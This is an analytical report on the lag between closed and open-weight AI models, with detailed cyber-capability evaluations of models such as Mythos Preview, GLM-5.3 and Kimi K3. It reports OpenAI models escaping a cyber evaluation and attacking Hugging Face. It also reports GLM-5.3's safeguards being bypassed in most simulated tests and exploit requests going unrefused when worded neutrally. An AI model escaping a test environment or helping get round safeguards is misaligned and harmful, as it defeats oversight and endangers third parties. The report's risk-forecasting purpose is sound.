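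Closed developers have some control over this route. They can close the accounts of suspected distillers, or limit their strongest models to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. An open developer can then learn only from the best model it can access. Restricting access might therefore lengthen the lag, even if the closed developer's only aim was to keep attackers out.

### Further training of public weights

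Once a base model is public, anyone can continue training it. DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, which it made by training V3's base model further, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 139.9 on the ECI, up from V3's 133.1, while the estimated total of training operations rose by only about 6 per cent. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that gain is nearly six months of progress.

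Some updates gain less. A new version of R1 in May 2025 added about two points, while Alibaba raised its largest Qwen3 model by six points between April and July 2025 with no change in the estimated training operations. Z.AI later improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability through post-training alone.

A shortage of chips slows this route less than it slows training a new base model. But developers need realistic practice tasks with answers that a program can check, and the closed companies may have better tasks. The lag would grow if open developers released only finished models and kept the base weights private, or stopped releasing weights altogether.

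### When an open developer closes its models

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued in an essay that open-source AI was the path forward, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Had Meta published the weights, an open model would have matched Gemini 3 Pro less than five months after its release. Instead, no open model in the table had done so by 28 May, more than six months after the release.

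Alibaba has become less open and now offers its strongest Qwen models only as a service, while Baidu began releasing weights after the success of R1. Epoch AI attributes these decisions to business incentives, government strategy and the beliefs of chief executives, all of which are harder to forecast than the price of computing.

The loss of one developer matters less if others are close behind. Mistral Large 2 came out one day after Llama 3.1 405B, and both outscored GPT-4. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the first open model to outscore o3, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so 16 days later. Kimi K2.6 was the first to outscore GPT-5, and four days later DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which CAISI judged about as capable. If only Moonshot had closed its models, those lags would not have changed much. The effect would be much larger if an export control or a change in Chinese policy stopped several developers at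 once.

### Eleven lags and a backtest

The May 2026 ECI table can be used to test whether past lags would have predicted later ones. Each closed model below set a new high score on release. Its match is the first open model with a higher point estimate, and the lag is the time between the two releases, so these lags are longer than Epoch AI's day-by-day averages. The forecast is the median of all lags that had already ended when the closed model came out, so it uses only information available at the time.

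| Closed model | First open model to outscore it | Lag (months) | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, Jul 2024 | 16.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Feb 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, Jul 2024 | 5.2 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, Jul 2024 | 2.3 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jun 2024 | Phi-4, Dec 2024 | 5.7 | – | – |
| o1-preview, Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, Jan 2025 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 0.9 too long |
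| o1, Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, Jul 2025 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 1.7 too short |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, Jul 2025 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.2 too long |
| o3, Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5, Jan 2026 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 4.2 too short |
| o3-pro, Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5, Jan 2026 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 2.4 too short |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | Kimi K2.6, Apr 2026 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.2 too short |
| GPT-5 Pro, Oct 2025 | Kimi K2.6, Apr 2026 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 1.2 too short |

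(o1-mini, released on the same day as o1-preview, scored slightly higher. R1 outscored both.)

The forecasts were off by about two months on average and a little over four at most, which is a lot for a lag of only four to nine months. Most were too short, which is the safer mistake because it gives defenders more time than they expected. The forecasts for o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each about a month too long.

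Forecasting with the mean would have cut the average error slightly, to 1.7 months, but GPT-4's 16-month lag would have raised the early forecasts. The forecast for o1-preview would have been eight months, and defenders who relied on it would have had nearly four months less to prepare than they expected.

The lags also depend on very small differences in score. Kimi K2.5 beat o3-pro by 0.09 points. If it had fallen just short, o3-pro's lag would have been 9.9 months instead of 7.6. R1's May 2025 version missed o1 by 0.64 points. If it had matched o1, o1's lag would have been 5.3 months instead of 7.2. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model is often ten points wide, so uncertainty in the scores alone can put a lag off by a couple of months.

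In the table, the four closed models released since April 2025 had lags averaging eight months, while the six before them, leaving out GPT-4, averaged under five. A forecast based only on recent cases would therefore give a longer lag than one based on all of them. Cloutier and colleagues find the opposite trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning with an advance at a closed company, and find that open models take about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. On their tests, an open model needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they count as the start of the era of AI agents.

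If that trend continued, the next lag would be two or three months, compared with about eight based on the recent ECI pairs. The choice of starting model explains some of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro led the ECI when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and open models took longer to match it than to match Opus 4.5. The trend is also of limited use as a forecast because it is hard to know at the time that a model has started an era. The UK AI Security Institute likewise warns against extrapolating its own estimates of the lag on cyber tasks.

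### From the spread to a range

The eleven lags leave out the closed models that no open model had matched by 28 May 2026. Six of these had set new high scores, from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. Leaving them out makes lags look shorter than they are, because slow matches have not happened yet. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, deals with this problem. It treats each unmatched model's lag as longer than the model's age so far, by an unknown amount.

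Applied to all 17 closed models, the method gives these chances that an open model has outscored a closed one:

| Months since the closed model's release | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an open match | 6% | 38% | 80% | 90% |

The lag has about a four-in-five chance of being between four and nine and a half months. For GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, that range means an open-weight model would match it between late August 2026 and early February 2027. Operators who need ten months to secure their controllers, and who learn of a danger on the day the closed model comes out, would have about a one-in-ten chance of finishing before an open-weight model can do the same.

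Even this range is probably too narrow. The eleven lags come from only six open releases, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The calculation also assumes that the next closed model will be like the earlier ones, which would be wrong if there were a sudden jump at the frontier.

### Sudden jumps at the frontier

On 11 September 2024, the best closed model led the best open one by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The next day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, and the lead grew to almost eight points. By December, Epoch AI found o1 ahead of the best open model by 20 percentage points on GPQA and by 29 on the hardest problems in MATH. A forecast extrapolated from that summer would have predicted hardly any lag.

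How long open models took to catch up with o1-preview depends on the test. R1 outscored it on the ECI after 4.3 months, but Cloutier and colleagues find a lag of 8.5 months on their composite. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks solved by writing code. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open model had matched its advance on WeirdML. The analysis rests on few data points and its conclusions are tentative, but writing programs for unfamiliar problems is closer to what an attacker needs than answering exam questions.

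The source of a jump gives some idea of how long the closed lead will last. GPT-4 was largely a jump in scale, trained with nearly 40 times the operations of the best open model at the time, and a very rich company took 16 months to release an open model that outscored it. The o1 jump came from a new method that others could copy cheaply. A future jump could combine greater scale, an unpublished method and restricted access, so that open developers could neither afford to match the model nor distil it. The eleven past lags would then be a poor guide to how long open models would take to catch up.

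Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, which rises smoothly with more training, from its capabilities, such as solving coding problems, which may emerge abruptly. An open model might therefore match a closed one on an index months before or after it can carry out an attack that the closed one can.

### Cases with no warning

The warning time is zero or negative if the weights are already public when someone makes the finding.

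An open model could develop a dangerous capability before any closed model does. Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to develop such capabilities first, but they assume that dangerous capabilities require high general performance. A developer might avoid that requirement by concentrating on one skill, since distillation suggests that narrow skills take far fewer resources to acquire than broad ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 likewise points out that a model can catch up in coding while remaining behind in other areas or overall. Open models may already lead on some combinations of tasks. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues wrote that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite of software engineering, web research and office tasks, although they still preferred Fable 5 for their own work.

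A warning can also fail because someone finds a better way to use weights that are already public. V3 would have tested below o1-preview on its release day, but by 20 January, four weeks later, further training of the same base model had produced R1, which was well above o1-preview. DeepSeek did this training, but the base weights were public, so another skilled team could have done something similar. DeepSeek also improved another company's model, Qwen2.5, four months after its release by distilling R1 into it.

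Testing sometimes reveals an ability that a public model already has without further training. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes, which users had not yet received as updates, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Anyone could already download GLM-5.3, so a defender who first learned of the danger from that report had no warning time.

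The only way to gain time in such cases is to forecast the improvement, which testers could do by adding a margin to an open model's score for what further training might achieve. Past gains of two to seven ECI points correspond to two to six months of frontier progress. The largest came from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning one, which developers now usually do before release, so a seven-point margin may be larger than current models need. But the next new training method could produce an equally large gain, and people could apply it to every open model already released.

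### A date or an order of events

On the ECI, open models have followed closed ones more reliably than they have kept to a fixed lag, so a forecast could be only that an open model will follow, with no date. By point estimate, no open model has held the top score since GPT-4 came out, and by the end of April 2026 open models had matched every closed leader released between March 2023 and October 2025. A timing error of two months, which is normal for a dated forecast, would not make this forecast wrong.

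But operators cannot tell from the order alone whether a ten-month programme is worth starting or whether they should look for something faster. They also need dates, and the early end of the range is the most useful. A repair that takes three months would very probably be finished before an open model matched the closed one, while a six-month repair would come too late in more than a third of cases.

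Closed models are also less certain to lead in some capabilities than in general scores. In Interconnects, Lambert expects open models to remain in perpetual catch-up overall but to stay close behind in coding, because programmers publish so much code and a computer can check whether a program works. Finding flaws in software draws on the same skill, so a forecast of that ability should allow for a shorter lag than the general index suggests, and for the possibility that an open model gets there first.

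## Cyber capabilities: what followed the warning of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could find software flaws and build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so they could repair important software first, and warned that similar models would follow. Developers of open-weight models and independent testers have since published enough results to compare the warning with what happened.

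### A finding and two forecasts

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could find complex vulnerabilities, but that its exploits worried Anthropic more. In internal tests, the model turned flaws into partial attacks and combined these into complete ones. Cheng and colleagues call this a "step-change" over earlier models and cite it as a main reason for restricting access.

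Outside testers also saw a jump, which matters because a developer has some interest in making its model sound formidable. In June Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single score, the Cyber ECI, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, the ability that worried Anthropic most, so the result supports its warning. The British institute AISI saw some of the largest jumps since it began testing cyber capabilities in 2023, from Mythos Preview and from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month as Mythos Preview.

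Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), forecast that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". These are separate forecasts, since capabilities could spread without much harm if defenders repair their software in time or if attackers lack other things they need. On the first, Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected other companies to have models of this class in six to twelve months, or between October 2026 and April 2027.

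### AISI's lag study of July 2026

Three months after the announcement, AISI published its first estimate of the lag on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed models on the same tests.

One group of tests consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each of which exercises a particular skill, such as finding a flaw, analysing a compiled program or breaking weak cryptography. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need:

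| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice, 1 to 3 years' experience | 25 |
| Practitioner, 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert, 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI used only the 70 of its 96 tasks for which it had older results. When it ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, the open models matched the same closed models, so the result did not depend on the token budget. The study included only eight expert tasks, so it provides little evidence about the level that would worry a well-defended organisation most.

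The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI calls "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill that the next step required or failed to keep track of a long plan. The difference matters for a forecast because developers train all their models to carry out long plans, whether or not they care about hacking.

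The range of four to seven months comes from these results and applies to GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open models. V4 Pro did worse on the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier on cyber tasks even when it was new, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on that test. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

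AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives few details about these internal measurements, so outsiders cannot check how much of the narrowing comes from the choice of models.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may have differed.

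The low prices of open models can make up for some of their lag, because a model often does better with more tokens. Lyptus Research used 291 cyber tasks to measure how long a task models could complete, based on the time a human would take. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when its budget rose from two million tokens to ten million. Task lengths had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so using five times as many tokens was equivalent to about ten months of progress. Lyptus put open models 5.7 months behind. Nobody has shown that open models gain as much from extra tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex did. If they do, an attacker using a cheap open model with a larger token budget could do what a newer closed model does with a small one.

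AISI notes that it made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance, so the open models are probably slightly better than it measured. But it also notes that its simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a guarded network would be harder for any model.

AISI also declined to use the lag to make a prediction. The best open model had caught up with closed models from February, but AISI wrote that this "is not predictive" of whether open models would repeat the April jump. As of July, these data were not enough to tell when an open model would match Mythos Preview.

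### What American testers found in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US centre CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and got much the same result. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model resembled Opus 4.6, released in February, in cyber capabilities and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall capabilities. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June, so the lag was about four months on cyber tasks and six in general. This fits Lambert's view that open models stay closest to closed ones in coding and related skills.

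Mythos Preview was still well ahead of GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the models on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets points for each stage of an attack it reaches, up to full control of the program. GLM-5.2 reached 21 per cent of the stages and Mythos Preview 57 per cent. On a set of 285 hard hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent, Mythos Preview 66 per cent and GPT-5.5 71 per cent. Because GPT-5.5 was on sale to the public, an attacker who could get past its safeguards already had a rough equivalent of Mythos Preview for some kinds of work.

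CAISI turned off the filters around the closed models for these comparisons but left every model's refusal training in place. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards, because their wording contained no sign of a malicious purpose.

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both main tests. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 for GLM-5.2 and 76 for the leading American models. On the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the leading models. K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company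 networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

Neither open model gained full control of the program in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading closed models did so in 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. This evidence was out of date a few weeks later, when Z.ai had an open-weight model that could gain full control.

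The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain K3's weakness at exploits. The American government has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. Answers collected from Claude would therefore contain little about building exploits, and a model trained on them would do well on general tests and poorly on exploit tests. If that is right, restricted access and filters lengthen the time open-weight models take to acquire the most dangerous skills. But K3's developers may instead have put little effort into hacking, which would produce the same pattern.

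### GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its safety tests. It reported a score of 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real. Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's restricted model, had scored 83.8 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 83.6. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* noted at the time that nobody had independently verified the results.

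The lead over Mythos 5 is too small to mean anything. noze's *GLM-5.3*, citing the model's documentation, reports that Z.ai gave the model one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks. The 0.7-point lead is about eleven tasks, and chance alone can move such a score by nearly a point in either direction. Z.ai also ran the test inside Claude Code, Anthropic's program for giving a model tools, so the score depends partly on a rival's software.

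The security company Irregular found another reason to be cautious about bug-finding scores. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training had helped in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same. Memory therefore probably inflates all such scores, which makes them less reliable for predicting how well a model would do on unfamiliar code than for comparing models.

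By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is far behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. In a six-hour test called ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). But the April forecast concerned Mythos Preview, so Mythos 5 is the wrong model for checking it. ExploitBench results from three separate tests allow a rough comparison with Mythos Preview.

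| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Opus 4.8: 38.1%; GPT-5.5: 40.7%; Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| Joint test, July, from The Decoder | GLM-5.2: 24.4%; Kimi K3: 32.2% | Leading US models: 76.2% |
| Z.ai's own test, August, from Exame | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 76.5%; Mythos 5: 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the joint test than in CAISI's earlier one, so differences of that size can come from how the test is set up. GLM-5.3 scored less than three points below Mythos Preview, but more than twenty points below the closed models from the same summer.

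GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's private benchmark of exploit tasks, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4 per cent of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic on 29 September, conclude that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Using simple techniques that did not work on Claude, they also bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

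Both companies gain from a high score for GLM-5.3, because Z.ai wants customers and Anthropic has argued that unprotected open models are dangerous. CAISI, which sells no models, published its own assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but that ranking does not show how far it is behind closed models. Irregular also called GLM-5.3's result the strongest it had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's 13 scenarios each require an attack with several dependent stages, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. Irregular had begun to see this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 may therefore be further behind closed models on long attacks than on single exploits.

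GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share the same base model, and Z.ai attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning on longer and more varied practice tasks. Z.ai's account implies that it trained the skill directly, which weakens the hope that keeping Mythos Preview away from distillers would hold back open models' exploit skills. Outsiders have not seen the training data, so they cannot rule out that answers from closed models helped.

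### The date from which Epoch AI counts

In October Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 had not matched Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview had come out a little over six months before that report, according to the scores in Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Released | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
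| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | September | 171 |

Mantell and Stewart write that the best open model of the day scores about as well as the top closed models of six to seven months before. Epoch AI must be counting back from the date of its analysis, 16 October, which gives mid-March to mid-April, the period between GPT-5.4 and the two April models. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release at the end of August would give late January or February, before GPT-5.4 existed, yet GLM-5.3 outscores GPT-5.4. Counted from release to release, GLM-5.3 is between five and six months behind GPT-5.4, and it has not caught up with Mythos Preview.

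The five-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is not conclusive either. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 might already count as matching Mythos Preview under the rule Epoch AI uses for its general index, which treats near-ties as matches, but it does not under the strict rule.

ExploitBench is the more relevant measure for someone worried about a particular kind of attack, such as a working exploit against a browser, and on it an open model matched Mythos Preview in August. The Cyber ECI is more relevant to whether an open model is as good as Mythos Preview across cyber work, and it suggests that open models were not quite there in October.

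### The warning time, from the actual dates

The forecast became public on 7 April, so that is *F*, the date when people who could act learned of the finding. *O*, the date when open weights with the same capability came out, depends on what counts as the same. None of the news reports gives the exact day Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but Kumari places the release in August, which agrees with the two weeks that Z.ai announced on the 14th.

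| Event taken as the match | Date | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 announced, weights still private | 14 August | 129 days |
| GLM-5.3's weights published, after two weeks | about 28 August | about 143 days |
| An open model with a higher Cyber ECI than Mythos Preview | not by 16 October | more than 192 days |

The warning time was therefore either a little under five months or more than six. Z.ai's delay added two weeks, about a tenth of the time defenders would otherwise have had. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai attributed the delay to the model's ability to find and exploit flaws.

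Given these dates, Anthropic's estimate of six to twelve months was too long if GLM-5.3 counts as a match, and the error was dangerous because defenders had less time than the estimate implied. A defender who planned for the early end of the range would have expected the first rival in October, but it arrived at the end of August. The range referred to other companies in general, and GPT-5.5 came close within weeks. AISI's lag of four to seven months would have predicted a date between early August and early November, which includes the right date, although AISI had said not to use the lag that way. Epoch AI's average lag of four months on its general index would have predicted early August, about three weeks too early.

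Extending the old trend would have produced a less accurate forecast. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open models were four to seven months behind it, so at their previous pace open models would have taken eleven to fourteen months to catch up, until between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 got close in under five months because open models also jumped. This is only one case, and it involves a skill that responded well to further training, so a closed-model lead in another ability might last longer.

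In the invented example, the operators of industrial controllers needed ten months. If they had begun work on 7 April, they would finish on 7 February 2027, more than five months after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A well-funded group could in principle have needed even less time than the table shows, because GLM-5.2's weights were public from 16 June and anyone with Z.ai's skill and practice tasks could have begun similar training from them.

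### Tests since October

the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that, in a November test by the evaluation company Vals, an open DeepSeek model completed an average of 73 per cent of the tasks across two simulated company networks, against 81 per cent for the restricted model that OpenAI offers to trusted partners as Daybreak. One network was open to attack through a public website, and in the other the model had to get from one company into a second. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. Nikil Ravi of Vals said open models were starting to catch up with the best closed ones, and the company's head, Rayan Krishnan, thought restrictions on closed models might achieve less than their developers hoped.

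A gap of eight points cannot be converted into a number of months, and a large difference in ability may not show up on a test where strong models score 70 or 80 per cent. AISI's next test did not have this limit. On 1 December it published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with ordinary protections and no deliberate route of attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that summer, failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI also reported that the models did original security research during the test, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

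The test network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one of the usual protections, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to the Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

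This result starts a new forecast for open models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after placing the model in its highest category of cyber risk in a post called *Path to Astra*. If open models lag by four to seven months, one would match Astra between early January and early April 2027. The general warning came with the model, but an organisation that learned only in December that a fairly well-protected network could be compromised would have one to four months before an open model caught up.

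### Whether severe harm followed

The forecast of severe harm is harder to check because people worded it differently. Anthropic said the fallout "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos. An autumn without severe harm would not refute Anthropic's statement, which says only "could", but it would count against Wiblin's.

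Lambert had argued in early October that this forecast was failing. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had, by all measures, crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview alarming. Anyone had been able to download it for over a month, but he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with clearly more incidents but not a different kind of risk.

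The weak point in Lambert's comparison is the step from August to April. Defenders had nearly five months between the two dates, and the organisations with access to Mythos Preview used them to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. An open release in April would have come before any repairs they made in that time. If the warning worked even partly, a mild outcome in September does not show that it was exaggerated. But if few of the fixes had reached users by August, Lambert's comparison is fairer than it looks. A month is also a short time to judge by, because attackers have to learn a new tool before they can use it on a large scale.

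Later in October, people gave the name "Black October" to a run of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. The vulnerabilities included PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service many companies use to store and manage code. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that emergency responders were strained.

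Lambert partly revised his view on 30 October. He largely stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it", and noted that he is not a cyber expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for people who had not expected turbulence, because the industry would have to change how it works with software, at some cost. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had spoken soberly of a period of instability. He still rejects the idea of a weapon that cripples public infrastructure, and distinguishes between technology companies having to work very hard and public services going down. He thinks the trouble has so far been confined to those who run large digital products.

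Lambert's best evidence for a mild reading is that finding an exploit is only one step of several in an attack. Epoch AI's Firefox test shows how far open models have come, since the exploits worked on six versions of a browser with over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But, as Lambert points out, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. Finding the exploit used to require rare skill, however, and GLM-5.3 did it cheaply.

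Some critics told Lambert that AI safety researchers had never predicted a true disaster. He replied that how people hear a warning matters as much as its wording, and that the idea of a cyber weapon had reached the federal government. The quotations he collected include at least one plain prediction of disaster, but Anthropic's own forecast was more careful. Anyone judging whether the forecast succeeded must first decide which version they mean.

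The wave of disclosures cannot settle it either, because defenders often find the vulnerabilities that are disclosed. Z.ai said in August that GLM-5.3 had already helped it record 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. A rising count might mean that attackers are getting stronger, that defenders are, or both. The number of attacks that caused damage would be a better measure. Lambert expects the count to level off once defenders have worked through the old flaws. He also notes that the crypto industry was losing money to hackers long before these models, which makes the theft from Binance weak evidence too.

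### Which models attackers used

Blaming open models for harm requires evidence that attackers used them, and published accounts so far do not provide it. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, without saying which models were involved. Lambert does not name the models attackers used in October's incidents. Fasano and colleagues assess what GLM-5.3 makes available to malicious actors but describe no case of one using it.

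The best-documented AI attack of the year came in July, when OpenAI's own closed models escaped a cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, whose platform hosts many open models. No criminal directed them. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence, which supports Lambert's argument that open models also help defenders. The attack also shows that a closed model with a new dangerous capability can do damage before any open model catches up.

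Open models could have played a large part in October's attacks despite the lack of public evidence. The developer of a closed model can trace an attack to an account and report it, but Z.ai has no such records for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. Better evidence would have to come from machines seized from attackers or from hosting companies willing to examine what their customers ran.

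## Biological and chemical capabilities: a warning that is harder to read

Testers can find out whether a model can break into a browser by letting it try. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so developers rely on question sets, expert opinion and harmless laboratory work. When that evidence has been unclear, OpenAI and Anthropic have assumed the model had the dangerous capability and added safeguards. That is a reasonable way to run a service, but the date of such a decision is a poor basis for forecasting when open-weight models will have the capability, because a company may become unable to rule out a danger long before the danger exists.

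### From "on the cusp" to "High"

In February 2025 OpenAI published its safety tests of Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web at length and writes reports. OpenAI rated it Medium for chemical and biological risk, because the feature could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The next level, High, was for meaningful help to novices. OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of this level and expected them to reach it "in the near future". It encouraged others to prepare, for example by improving the physical security of materials that an attacker would need. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines these levels, still stated in April that even the company's best models without safeguards could not yet pose severe biological risks.

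Anthropic went further in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use biological weapons. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025), who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, treated this as a leading indicator for other models, including open ones. He argued that Anthropic had no secret technique and that other developers would reach the same capability within months. He accepted that Anthropic might be mistaken about the risk, that few people want to cause such harm, and that laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than knowledge. He also described an earlier test in which Anthropic found that a DeepSeek model had few guardrails against dangerous biological requests but was not yet very capable in the field.

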